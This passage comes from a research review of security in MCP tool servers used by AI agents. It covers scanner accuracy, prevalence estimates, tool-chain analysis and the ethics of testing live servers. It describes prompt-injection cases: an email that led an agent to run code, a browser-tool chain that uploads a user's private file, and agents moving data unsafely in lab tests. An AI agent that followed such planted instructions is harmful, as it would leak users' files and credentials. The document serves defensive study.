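The match is so close that Pynt almost certainly calculated its figures this way, although its press release states that 52% of three-server systems "were found to be at high risk". Either Pynt described the 72% and 13% wrongly, or it applied a formula for separate groups to groups that overlap. Its wording favours the second explanation, because it describes the 72% as having "at least one sensitive capability" and the 9% as combining both traits. If so, the correct figures are 33% and 75%. Knowing how many of the 281 servers are in each group would show which explanation is right.

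Whichever version is right, the result is the share of random sets that contain both traits. VentureBeat reported it as a "92% probability of exploitation", which is a different claim. Estimating that probability would require a time period and an estimate of how many attackers are trying, and it would have to account for models that ignore planted text and users who refuse a tool call. Pynt successfully attacked some real setups, for example with an email that led an agent to run code, but this doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

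The threat grows more slowly as the number of servers increases, although VentureBeat also wrote that it "compounds exponentially" with each server. With overlapping groups, the second server adds 13 percentage points and the tenth adds about 4.

The result depends almost entirely on the 13% of servers that let in untrusted text, because around 98% of three-server sets already include a sensitive capability. The 13% figure depends partly on how untrusted text is defined. If a database counts as untrusted whenever customers type in their own names, many more servers qualify. If the figure doubled to 26%, nearly 60% of three-server sets would have at least one such server.

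### Tool chains within one server

Zha and colleagues looked for specific chains instead of general traits. Their program, SCAN-MCP, has five steps:

1. Find the code that runs when a model calls each tool.
2. Have a language model list where the tool takes in data and what sensitive operations it performs.
3. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, ask the model whether the first could supply data to the second or create a condition that the second needs.
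4. Keep sequences of two to four tools that start with untrusted input, pass data along at least once, and end in an operation that could affect the server or expose data to the network.
5. Have the model write a test for each sequence, with an effect that a person could observe, such as a new file.

The program reports each sequence that passes all five steps. In the collection of 10,121 servers, it produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) were about chains and the rest about single tools.

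To check the reports, analysts ran the proposed tests for a random sample of 100 servers in an isolated virtual machine. The sample included 20 reported chains, and 19 worked as predicted. The analysts then called only the last tool of each confirmed chain, from the same starting state and with the same privileges, and tried several kinds of input. They couldn't reproduce any of the effects. This is the best evidence that combining tools creates problems of its own, since testing the last tool alone would probably have missed all 19.

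One confirmed chain involved a widely used server for controlling a browser. A model could open an attacker's web page, click its file-selection button, and upload a private file from the user's machine. The first two tools seem to affect only the browser, and the third seems to be an ordinary upload. The vendor at first considered the problem outside its security scope, but about two weeks later it changed how the server handles uploads.

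In these tests the analysts chose the tool calls themselves, so the results show what the tools allow. They apply directly to an open server where a stranger can call tools in any order, but they don't show that a model would follow planted instructions through three or four steps.

The 8,422 reports don't show how many servers are vulnerable, because one server can produce many reports and several reports can describe the same flaw. Merging reports that share a final tool and a type of problem reduces the total to 6,848, but the number of separate flaws is still unknown. The total also depends on how strictly the program filters its suggestions. Without the evidence filters, it produced 96 chain reports on the same 100 servers, and the analysts confirmed 27.

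The success rate of 19 in 20 doesn't justify concluding that about 8,000 chains in the whole collection are real, because the sample doesn't resemble the collection closely enough. The collection had 83 chain reports per 100 servers, compared with 20 in the sample. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of all chain reports but none of the 20 that the analysts checked. Chains of four tools, which have more places to fail than shorter ones, made up 15% of the sample's chains and 26% of the collection's.

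Nine of the 100 servers had at least one confirmed chain, which is the closest result to a prevalence figure. Allowing for the small sample, this suggests that roughly 5% to 16% of servers in the collection have at least one. The true share may be higher, since the program misses some chains.

### The sets of servers people install

None of these surveys observed which servers people use together. *Parasites in the Toolchain* counted roles on each server and then chose its own combinations to attack. Pynt appears to have calculated its figures for sets of servers. Zha and colleagues excluded chains that cross between servers because data can pass between them in too many ways to analyse at scale. Rapid7's version of Beek's survey also rates most single servers as low risk and attributes the danger to combinations, but does not count them.

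Laboratory tests show that agents can move data between servers. *MCPHunt* (2026) ran agents with eight servers connected at once, including ones for files, a database, web pages and shell commands. In three versions of a deliberately risky environment, GPT-5.4 moved data unsafely in 19% to 27% of cases. In harmless environments, no model tested did so. The researchers chose the eight servers, so the results can't show how many users have a similar set.

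The sets of servers people install could be safer or more dangerous than random ones. A developer might install five servers that all read documentation, which would add little risk. But a common office setup of web reader, file access and email has the whole pattern with only three servers. One widely installed web reader could also affect more users than hundreds of obscure servers.

Tounoussi and colleagues collected configuration files that are the closest thing to a record of real tool sets, and they suggest that future research examine servers declared in the same file. Researchers could label the tools on those servers and count how many files contain all three parts of the pattern. Snyk's scanner collects similar information when people run it on their own computers, but Snyk's announcement gives no totals.

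Such a count would still be approximate. Many AI applications have their own tools for reading files or browsing the web, so a single added server could complete the pattern even if the file lists no others. A user may also configure ten servers but switch on only two for a given task. This is why Meta's rule applies to a session. Measuring sessions would require the host application's records of which tools were available in each one.

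## How many reported weaknesses are real

Zha and colleagues' program produced 27,123 reports, but analysts tested only the 150 that came from a sample of 100 servers. Most surveys of source code similarly leave most reports untested, because a program can scan a whole registry without help, while a person has to read the code, set up the server and try an attack to check a single report. Published totals are therefore mostly counts of what a scanner flagged, and researchers have to estimate from a small sample how many of those reports are real.

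### From an alert to a reproduced effect

Take the earlier case in which the support server's `write_file` tool doesn't check file names. Evidence of this flaw can come at three levels:

- An alert means that some code matches a pattern. A scanner might flag `write_file` because it opens a file whose name is stored in a variable.
- A plausible path means that a person or a more careful program has followed the file name from the tool's input to the line that opens the file, and found no check on the way.
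- A reproduced effect means that a tester has run the server in a sandbox and made it write a file outside the shared folder.

The scanner would raise the same alert for a log file whose name the programmer chose. Something outside the code may still block a plausible attack path. Even reproducing the effect shows only that it occurs on the test copy, since the company's real server might run with tighter permissions.

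Zha and colleagues use similar levels of evidence. Each of their 27,123 reports includes a proposed test, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than a plausible path alone, but only the 124 that analysts reproduced count as confirmed.

The standard of proof makes a large difference to how many results count as correct. Li and Gao ran the code scanner Semgrep with its default rules on servers from several directories, then checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand. They counted a result as correct if a tool's input reached a dangerous function without validation, and 37 of the 41 passed (90%). Zha and colleagues also ran Semgrep, but they counted an alert as correct only if they could reproduce its effect in a sandbox, and 27 of 141 passed (19%).

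The standard of proof doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different servers and Li and Gao judged whole servers instead of single alerts. But it probably explains much of it, since finding an unchecked path in this kind of code is fairly easy, while making something harmful happen at the end of it is harder.

Even the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities needs this kind of checking. Shi, Fu and colleagues searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" in February 2026 and found 116 entries, of which only 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records and kept 24. Part of the reason is that "MCP" also stands for other things.

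### Correcting a count for false alarms

A scanner's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall is the share of real problems that it finds. A scanner that flags every server has perfect recall but poor precision. One that flags only a single obvious case may have perfect precision while missing almost all of the real problems.

Researchers can correct a prevalence figure for false alarms by multiplying it by the scanner's precision, the share of its alerts that are real. Kraishan did this for the servers in the official registry. A scanner using 31 text patterns flagged 152 of 14,353 servers (1.06%) for command injection, in which a tool's input can end up running as a command. Kraishan checked 42 of these alerts by hand and judged 7 to be real, a precision of 0.17. Multiplying 1.06% by 0.17 gives 0.18%, or about 25 servers instead of 152.

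Kraishan did the same for seven classes of weakness, with 42 alerts from each, or 294 in total. Each class's sample included at most one alert per server. Kraishan shuffled the alerts so that the standard for one class wouldn't drift as the work went on, and counted undecidable cases as false alarms. Another 120 files, in which the scanner had found nothing, were included to check for missed problems. One person labelled all 414 items, so there is no way to tell how often a second person would have agreed.

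| Class | Servers flagged | Share before correction | Correct alerts, of 42 | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network exposure without a login | 1,373 | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Software dependency with no fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetching a web address without checking it | 191 | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Command injection | 152 | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
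| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 99 | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
| Passing a caller's token on to another service | 98 | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |

(The scanner had an eighth class, tool poisoning, but it raised no alerts there to check.)

The correction changes the ranking as well as the figures. Command injection, which was fourth, swaps places with token passing, which was last. The scanner does well when a single line of code is enough to confirm a weakness, as with a dependency that has no fixed version. It does badly on command injection because a text pattern can't show where a command's text came from or whether an earlier step made it safe.

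Before correction, 1,599 servers (11.14%) had at least one alert that Kraishan classed as high severity, meaning network exposure, command injection or token passing. The corrected shares for these three classes in the table add up to 7.55%, which Kraishan reports as roughly 7.6%. Multiplying 11.14% by 0.56, the average precision of all 294 sampled alerts, would give only 6.2%. That average is too low here because the sample gave every class equal weight, whereas most high-severity alerts are about network exposure, where the scanner is fairly accurate.

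The network exposure class covers code that accepts connections from every network interface, turns authentication off, or lets scripts from any website read the server's responses. Its figure of 6.83% is much lower than the roughly four in ten live servers that need no credential in Zhou and colleagues' survey. The two figures are compatible because most registry entries are packages that people run on their own machines, while Zhou and colleagues counted only servers that were already on the internet.

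Kraishan also compares groups of servers, using uncorrected figures. High-severity alerts appeared on 44.2% of servers that use SSE, an older way of running MCP over a network, compared with 12.3% of those using its replacement and 9.3% of those with no remote address. Kraishan takes this as a sign that SSE servers have older, less maintained code. That may be right, but the share of alerts that are real could also differ between the groups, and nobody has checked. Larger projects also had more alerts, perhaps only because they have more code to match.

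### Is 7.6% a lower bound?

The corrected figures are only approximately lower bounds. Kraishan describes them as lower bounds because the method removes false alarms without adding back the problems the scanner missed.

There are two good reasons to think the real share is higher. First, Kraishan measured precision per alert but applied it to servers. The 4,719 alerts are spread over 2,465 combinations of server and class, an average of nearly two each, and the chance that at least one alert in a combination is real is higher than the chance that any single alert is.

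The scanner may also miss a lot. Of the 120 labelled files without alerts, 2 (1.7%) contained a real problem, in both cases token passing. Kraishan reports recall of at least 94% in every class, but this applies only to the labelled sample, which included a large share of the token-passing alerts and a tiny share of the files without alerts. The scanner read 248,817 files in total. If 1.7% of those without alerts contain a missed problem, the scanner missed about 4,000 files, although it flagged token passing on only 98 servers. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two files, and Kraishan's 95% interval for the miss rate corresponds to about 1,200 to 14,000 files. It also assumes that the 120 files are typical of the rest. Still, the true share of servers with this weakness could be many times the corrected 0.54%.

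The figures could also be too high. With only 42 checked alerts per class, the range is 0.09% to 0.32% for command injection and 5.40% to 7.92% for network exposure. More importantly, Kraishan read the code but never ran a server. For example, a server that accepts connections from every interface may be behind a firewall. If a weakness counted only when its effect had been reproduced, the corrected shares would probably fall again, perhaps by a lot. The 7.6% is therefore a cautious estimate of the share of servers that contain certain risky code, and the share that an attacker could exploit may be well below it.

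### When missed problems outnumber false alarms

The best measurements of recall come from agent skills, the folders of instructions that some agents load. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares results from three scanners for 61,990 skills on ClawHub, a public registry for the agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446.

To compare the scanners' accuracy, two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases where they disagreed. The 180 came from a pool of 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy. The first column of figures below isn't in the paper but is calculated from its published rates.

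| Scanner | Share of the pool flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 35% | 67% | 61% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs | 19% | 51% | 25% |
| Code patterns | 11% | 75% | 22% |

The pattern scanner has the best precision, although the difference from the language model is within the margin of error. But it finds barely a fifth of the skills that the two people thought deserved a flag. When recall is known, the full correction is:

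true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

For the pattern scanner, the corrected rate is 11.2% × 0.748 ÷ 0.217, or 39%. Correcting for precision alone gives 8%. The other two scanners must also come out at 39%, because the same human labels determine all their rates. So each scanner flagged fewer skills than it should have, even though between a quarter and a half of its alerts were wrong.

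The 39% isn't an estimate for the whole registry, because the 276 skills weren't randomly selected. The two people also flagged anything with a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a much lower bar than malice. The lesson for MCP surveys is that Kraishan's correction can only lower a figure, but the uncorrected figure may already be too low if the scanner has poor recall.

Precision also depends on how common the problem is, so researchers can't measure it on one collection and apply it to another. In a test reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones, a precision of 69%. If 1% of the skills in a registry of 10,000 were malicious, the scanner would, at the same error rates, catch 91 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flag about 5,400 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of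 its alerts would be correct.

### Scanners that flag nearly every server

The highest published share of MCP servers reported as risky is 96.89%, from Chen and colleagues, who ran existing security scanners on their MCPZoo collection in 2026. When they checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often gave conflicting results.

The hand check shows that the alerts are unreliable, but it doesn't give a better figure for the share of servers at risk. Halving the 96.89% to get about 48% would work only if each flagged server had exactly one alert. If each had five independent alerts with an even chance of being correct, about 94% of all servers would have at least one real problem. In practice, alerts aren't independent, because a scanner that misreads one line tends to misread similar lines on the same server. The true share could therefore be almost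 anywhere between 48% and 94%.

Even if every alert were correct, a label that applies to 97% of servers would be little help to someone choosing between two of them. Scanner developers can also change such a figure a great deal by reclassifying minor alerts. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports results from the scanner Schipper developed, and he also develops a site that indexes MCP servers. The scanner puts 63% of the servers in its lowest risk band, and more than half of its 45,525 findings come from a single code pattern of the lowest severity. If a headline counted every server with any finding, that pattern could account for much of the total.

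### Five scanners on the same 100 servers

Zha and colleagues compared their own program, SCAN-MCP, with four alternatives on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce every report in a sandbox:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
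| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The result for Cisco's scanner means little, because two reports are too few to judge it by and the mode tested mainly checks whether a tool's code matches its description. Among the other errors, Semgrep flagged dangerous functions that no input could reach, AI-Infra-Guard treated ordinary error messages as leaks, and the language model on its own proposed tool chains in which nothing passed from one tool to the next.

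The 83% should be treated with some caution because the researchers were judging their own tool. They applied the same test to every scanner, but SCAN-MCP's reports may have been easier to confirm because each includes a proposed attack and its predicted effect. A Semgrep alert points to a line of code, and the analyst has to work out an attack. However, reports counted as unconfirmed if a server needed an account or service that the analysts didn't have, so some of SCAN-MCP's 26 unconfirmed reports may be real weaknesses.

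High precision also came with lower recall. Analysts confirmed 58 single-tool problems that the language model had reported when used on its own, and SCAN-MCP had reported only 14 of them. It had reported 27 of the 70 confirmed problems from AI-Infra-Guard and 22 of the 27 from Semgrep. Anyone who used only SCAN-MCP would therefore have missed many problems that cruder tools found on the same servers.

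Some of these losses come from SCAN-MCP's filters, which discard reports without enough supporting evidence in the code. With the filters turned off, the program produced 519 reports and analysts confirmed 168, a precision of 32%. The filters therefore removed 325 unconfirmed reports and 44 confirmed ones. Without them, analysts would have to check more than eight extra reports for each extra problem they found. A developer with limited time would probably want the filters on, but someone estimating how common these problems are would want to know about the 44 confirmed reports that the filters remove.

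Counts that include only reproduced attacks are the most reliable evidence that problems exist, but they give little indication of how common those problems are. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) scanned 39,884 repositories and reproduced 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. In a separate test, they compared their tool with two others, which missed 64% and 73% of servers with known vulnerabilities.

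### Trend Micro's estimate of exploitable repositories

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, took alerts from about 19,000 MCP repositories and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Alerts left |
|---|---|
| An AI agent using Google's Gemini read the code | 17,558 |
| The same model reviewed its own alerts | just over 15,000 |
| The researchers drew a random sample | 2,287 |
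| An agent using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the sample | 438 |
| The researchers reviewed the rest by hand | 93 |

The 2,287 alerts are a sample of the 15,000, so most of the alerts missing from the last row were never judged false. Of the 438 alerts from the final agent, 93 (21%) were correct, which means that 4.1% of the 2,287 sampled alerts passed both later checks. Oliveira and Fiser call the 93 "genuinely exploitable" after manual review, but they don't describe running the attacks.

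Most of the other alerts failed because the agent ignored the context. For example, it flagged a way to sneak a write command into a database query on servers that already let callers write to the database. The researchers had also told the agent not to report missing logins, since these are so common in MCP, but 17% of the 438 alerts were still about missing logins.

The final estimate is that 600 to 1,650 of the 19,000 repositories, or 3.1% to 8.6%, contain exploitable vulnerabilities. The researchers multiplied 4.1% by 19,000 repositories to get a central estimate of about 770. But 4.1% is a share of alerts, so they should have multiplied it by the 15,000 alerts that the sample came from, which gives about 610 vulnerabilities.

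Some repositories contained more than one vulnerability, so the 93 confirmed cases came from only 68 repositories. The sample covered about 15% of the alerts, so scaling up gives at most about 450 repositories, or 2.3% of the total. The true number is likely lower, because a repository with several real alerts had several chances to enter the sample. The study's published upper figure allows for the final agent having wrongly discarded up to 40% of the real vulnerabilities. The same allowance raises 2.3% to about 3.9%, which is less than half the published figure.

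This means only that the published range is higher than the evidence supports. The share of MCP repositories that are vulnerable could still be 4% or more, because the calculation leaves out anything that the first agent overlooked or the second pass removed, and it deliberately excludes missing logins.

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 2,887 combinations of agent skill and repository that scanners had flagged, only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious once the researchers considered each skill's surrounding project. The percentage is a share of those flagged combinations, not of the 238,180 skills collected. The test was whether a skill fits the project it belongs to, and an attacker could pass it by writing a project to match the skill.

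### Reading a published percentage

The security company Enkrypt AI reported that one in three MCP servers "in production" had critical flaws and that 28% had command injection. The second figure is more than 150 times Kraishan's corrected 0.18%, and still 26 times the figure before correction. The servers themselves are unlikely to differ that much, so most of the gap probably comes from how each study counted. Four questions help with any figure of this kind:

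- What is the population? "In production" could mean listed, reachable or in daily use. It also matters whether servers that nobody scanned are left out or treated as clean. Schipper found 1,944 servers that would have received a good grade although his scanner had never read their code, and he labels them "insufficient evidence" instead.
- What is the unit? A share of alerts, tools, servers or repositories can differ several times over. Schipper sets Li and Gao's 833 flagged servers against all 67,057 entries they collected, but they scanned only four of their six registries. For mcp.so, the directory with the highest rate, they calculate 377 of 8,484, or 4.4%.
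- What does the detector count? It may need only a matching line of code, or it may need an unchecked path or a reproduced attack. Missing logins and tools that run commands by design may or may not be included.
- How much did people check by hand? Kraishan checked 6% of the alerts, Oliveira and Fiser 2.5%, and Zha and colleagues 0.6%. A small random sample can be enough to estimate precision, but only a check of unflagged cases can show how much the scanner missed.

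## Testing live servers, and the limits on doing so

Source code alone can't show how a particular installed copy of a server behaves. The support server, for example, might have a login check that works only when the operator turns on a setting. A code scanner finds the same check whether the setting is on or off. The company may also have put the server behind a gateway with its own login, which would make it safer than it looks from the code. Sending a single request without a credential shows what a stranger can get from the server.

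Where a server runs also affects what its tools can reach. On a rented cloud machine, `fetch_url` may be able to reach the cloud provider's internal credential service, which it couldn't do on a laptop. The company may also be running an old version with a flaw that the developer fixed months ago. Padilla lists old versions, wrapper programs and operators' settings among the reasons a live server can differ from its published code. Testers can detect some differences by comparing the tools a server lists with those in its repository, but two versions can list the same tools and behave differently.

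### Six levels of contact

| Step | What the tester sends | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read public listings | nothing to the server itself | what the developer has published |
| 2. Complete a handshake | an opening request such as `initialize` | that an MCP server is running, and usually its version |
| 3. List the tools | `tools/list` | what the server offers to this caller |
| 4. Call a harmless-looking tool | `tools/call` with ordinary input | whether the server lets this caller run the tool |
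| 5. Send test inputs | input that a well-written server would reject | signs of a flaw, such as an odd error or a long delay |
| 6. Confirm a flaw | a limited version of an attack | that an attacker could use the flaw |

Each step gives better evidence and carries more risk. The first three don't use the owner's tools. At the fourth, the tester runs a program on somebody else's machine, and a successful test at the sixth is a small break-in. Censys and Goldberg's team stopped at step 3. Wiz's researchers reached step 6 on a few servers, where they obtained temporary cloud credentials.

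### The trouble with calling an unknown tool

HTTP has a type of request meant only for reading, so a web scanner that sends only those requests will rarely change anything. MCP lacks this convention, and a client sends the same `tools/call` message whether it is searching a manual, deleting a customer record or paying a supplier.

Before calling a tool, a tester has only its name, description and annotations to go on. Many tools have no annotations, and in the comparison described earlier, roughly one description in ten didn't match the code. A tool that looks like a simple lookup might also email a manager or use up a paid allowance.

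If the support server had a tool called `send_refund`, the only full test would be to send a refund. A tester could instead leave out a required argument and see which error came back. An error requiring a login would show that the server checks its callers, while an error about the missing argument would suggest that it doesn't. But a carelessly written server might fill in a default value and send the refund anyway.

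Surveys therefore tend to have good evidence about tools that only read data but weak evidence about tools that take actions. Wiz, for example, found tools for changing or deleting records but never called them. Researchers would need the owners' help to find out how many of the payment servers in Stein's collection would let a stranger make payments.

### Padilla's audit of 414 servers

Padilla was less cautious and sent test inputs to hundreds of live servers. Padilla wrote a program, Corvus, for the audit and ran it on 414 of the 640 servers confirmed in July 2026. Corvus has 34 test modules, of which 13 examine what a server publishes about itself and 21 interact with the server. The modules cover ten categories of vulnerability that Padilla defined, but the audit left out denial of service because flooding a server to see whether it fails would disrupt it.

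Some of the interactive tests send malformed messages and check for errors that reveal internal details. Others give a tool arguments containing text that a database, command line or file system might treat as an instruction. Another test gives a page-fetching tool an internal address and times the response. Corvus also lists a server's tools twice to check whether they change within a session.

Each finding gets a confidence score:

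| Score | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 85–100 | direct confirmation that the server ran the tester's code |
| 71–84 | a long delay or another strong change in behaviour |
| 40–70 | a moderate delay |
| 1–39 | a matching text pattern only |

Corvus reports findings that score at least 40, and Padilla reviewed by hand those that scored at least 70. Padilla then built a separate demonstration for each finding rated critical or high and ran it against the live server. Padilla filed each of the resulting 68 reportable vulnerabilities as a GitHub security advisory, which a project's maintainers can read before the public does. When the study came out in August 2026, 19 advisories were public and 49 were under embargo, with a batch due for release in October.

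The counts from the test modules are much higher. Leaving out missing logins and tool poisoning, they are:

| Finding | Servers, of 414 |
|---|---|
| Accepts malformed messages | 52 |
| Command or database injection | 38 |
| Doesn't enforce its own input rules | 31 |
| Can be made to send requests to internal addresses | 29 |
| Gives access to files or data outside the intended area | 24 |
| Can pass an attacker's instructions to a model in tool output | 22 |
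| Reveals tokens or passwords | 18 |
| Shows signs of supply-chain risk | 14 |

These rows add up to 228, more than three times the number of advisories, although one server can appear in several rows. Unless a single advisory often covered several servers, most of these findings never led to one. Some were probably too minor to report, and others may have scored too low for manual review or failed it. Padilla doesn't report how many failed, so we can't calculate the scanner's precision, and the 68 advisories are much better evidence than the 228 findings.

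### How far to trust the audit

Padilla alone built the scanner, chose its thresholds and reviewed its findings. Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias and describes the thresholds as rules of thumb based on experience. A second reviewer could have checked a random sample of the findings without knowing their scores, much as researchers did for the agent skills discussed earlier.

The 414 servers may also differ from other live servers. The 226 that Padilla left out had refused the tests, sent replies in the wrong format or gone offline. Those that refused are probably better protected, so the audited set may overrepresent weaker servers. The audited servers also make up only about 2% of the 21,000 services that Censys found. If each of the 68 vulnerabilities were on a different server, 16% of the audited servers would have one, but this isn't an estimate for MCP servers in general.

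Some of the 68 advisories may have come from earlier work or local copies rather than from the scans of live servers. The scans ran from 15 to 24 July, but Padilla describes the advisories as the product of about ten weeks of research. Corvus is also described as communicating through stdio, the connection for local programs, even though the study excludes local servers.

According to Padilla, reading the code alone would not have revealed the flaws in three of the public cases. In the first, a document-search tool passed its input straight into a database query. In the second, a server inserted a caller's text into the instructions for a language model, and the text then appeared in the model's replies. These two flaws are in the code, though, so a careful reader could have found them, and a tester could have reproduced them on a local copy.

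The third case does depend on where the server runs. A page-fetching tool took 11.9 seconds to respond when Padilla gave it the address of the cloud credential service, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the service and that its credentials were therefore accessible. However, a working credential service normally answers within a fraction of a second, and a long wait is typical of a connection that gets no answer. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but not that it succeeded. Reading the response would have provided clearer evidence, but it could also have exposed the company's credentials to Padilla.

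The database test has a similar problem. Padilla sent an input that would make the query match every document, then confirmed the flaw from the larger size of the reply without reading or keeping the content. But the tester's machine has to receive the reply to measure it. On a customer database, the same test would have sent customer records to a stranger. If the tool had deleted matching documents instead of finding them, the test could have deleted every document.

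Some of Corvus's tests call every tool that a server offers, and the test for changing tool lists may call an arbitrary tool. Padilla limited the inputs to harmless or controlled ones but describes no rule for skipping tools that send messages, delete records or spend money.

### How three studies limited the risk

Kraishan stayed at step 1 and neither ran nor contacted any server. The study names no servers, and in the published data Kraishan replaced their identities with codes and shortened the evidence so that nobody could use the data as a list of targets. The scan still found a few passwords and keys that seemed to be live. Testing them would have meant using somebody else's credentials, so Kraishan instead reported them privately to the hosting platform and the services that had issued them, and withheld the affected records.

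Zhou and colleagues kept their tests of login systems to the fewest requests that would confirm a flaw. They used their own accounts and browser sessions, and when a full attack would have required taking over a real person's account, they stopped and tested the rest in a controlled environment. But they did make small changes to other people's systems by registering a test client with an arbitrary return address on 114 servers. They presumably also looked at the exposed customer system closely enough to describe its records.

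Padilla took more risk by sending test inputs to tools on other people's systems, including harmless commands to tools that run commands. As a result, the study covers kinds of flaw that the other two studies could not confirm on live servers.

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a guide to the ethics of computer-security research, sets out four principles for judging such choices:

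- Respect for persons: taking part in research should be voluntary and based on informed consent, and researchers should also respect people who are affected without being the subject of the study.
- Beneficence: researchers should avoid harm and weigh the likely benefits against the risks.
- Justice: the benefits and burdens should be shared fairly.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers should check the law, be open about their methods and answer for their actions.

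Padilla cites these principles but discusses only three, leaving out justice. On respect for persons, Padilla argues that the servers were public and required no login, and that the study kept no personal data from them. The claim about logins is doubtful, as explained earlier, and a public address is weak evidence of consent anyway. The company whose customer system was exposed had meant it to be internal, and its customers had even less say in who could test it.

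Both studies of live servers took steps to limit the load they placed on those servers. Zhou and colleagues found candidate servers in existing search indexes instead of scanning the internet themselves. Padilla allowed at most three simultaneous connections to each large hosting platform and one to each standalone address. Internet scanning teams commonly also identify themselves, publish a contact address and let owners opt out, but neither study mentions doing this.

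### Telling the people responsible

A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Padilla set this period at 90 days and describes it as a minimum. Since ten weeks is only 70 days, at least some of the 19 public advisories seem to have come out before the 90 days were up, perhaps because the maintainers had already fixed the flaws.

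Most of the maintainers were individual developers, and many had no security contact. Some fixed the problem within a day, some didn't reply for weeks, and others had abandoned projects that were still running. When Padilla couldn't identify a maintainer, the fallback was to post an issue with a security label on the project's page, which attackers can also read if the project is public.

An advisory also goes to the project's maintainers, who may not be the people running the server. If twenty companies run copies of the same program, its developer can publish a fix without knowing who they are, but each company still has to install it. A server that disappears after an advisory may have moved to a new address with the same flaw.

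Padilla's comparison with earlier work wrongly lists no disclosures by Zhou and colleagues or Sun and colleagues. Both groups reported their findings to the developers and obtained 9 and 67 CVE numbers respectively.

### What the law protects

In the United States, the main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under it. To qualify, researchers must work solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, design the research to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system, or its users, safer. The policy doesn't protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner.

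The policy focuses on people who had no authorisation or who knowingly went beyond the access they had. Listing the tools on a server with no login doesn't fit either description well. Making a search tool return records it was meant to withhold comes closer to the second.

The Justice Department's charging policy is only a partial safe harbour (a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions). According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the policy has no effect on civil claims, so a server's owner could still sue. The department can also change the policy without a new law.

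In the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids all unauthorised access whatever the motive, according to NCC Group, a security company that campaigns to reform the Act. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add a legal defence for researchers who follow certain safeguards, as reported in Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. No such defence was yet in force in May 2026, when the government included reform in its planned National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, but Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for.

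One scan can reach servers in dozens of countries, so no single country's policy protects a researcher completely. The owner's permission is a better safeguard, and some companies invite testing under published rules. A developer without a security contact is unlikely to have such rules.

### Running copies in a sandbox

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by running a server's public code on their own machines. They can call a tool that deletes records, check what it deleted and then reset the machine. Chen and colleagues built their MCPZoo collection for this kind of testing, and Zha and colleagues confirmed their reports entirely on local copies.

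A local copy can also give more direct evidence than a live server. Sun and colleagues modify each copy to record when input reaches a dangerous function, such as one that runs a command. A tester outside a live server has to infer this from an error or a delay. Sun and colleagues also send their tests through an AI agent in ordinary language, which shows whether a model will choose the vulnerable tool and pass on the harmful input.

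Even in a sandbox, an email tool connected to a real account sends real emails, so testers have to replace outside services with dummy ones or cut off the network. Zha and colleagues found that some flaws can't be confirmed without the real account or service.

A sandbox also can't show how real operators have set up their servers. For example, Sun and colleagues found a flaw in Bytebot, a popular program that lets an AI agent control a computer. An attacker could use the flaw to take full control of the container Bytebot runs in. The damage to a real user would depend on which files and passwords that container holds and what else it can reach. The study excludes login checks and deployment settings, and examining these is among the main reasons to test a live server. If a hosted service's code is private, nobody outside the company that runs it can copy the service into a sandbox.

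Researchers could combine the two methods by reproducing a flaw on a local copy, identifying the affected versions, and using handshakes to count the live servers that report those versions. They could then estimate how widespread the flaw is without attacking anyone's system. The count would be approximate, since developers sometimes fix a flaw without changing the version number, and an operator's gateway or settings may already block the attack.

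## Ranking systems by risk

A security team that finds 200 tool servers on its company's machines may have time to examine only ten this week. A ranking helps the team choose which ten. The team may also want to know which flaws to fix first and which servers to block today, and the three lists can differ. A server whose code nobody has read belongs near the top of the review list, but it has no known flaws to fix yet. An open customer database needs blocking at once, even if the team already understands the problem.

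### The ingredients

Six things matter most, and surveys measure some of them much better than others:

| Ingredient | Question | What surveys offer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the tools do? | Large counts, mostly from names, descriptions and code |
| Access | Who can call them? | Good counts for servers on the internet |
| Confirmed weakness | Has anyone shown that a flaw works? | Small samples |
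| Value of the data | What would a thief get? | A few cases, and estimates based on occupations |
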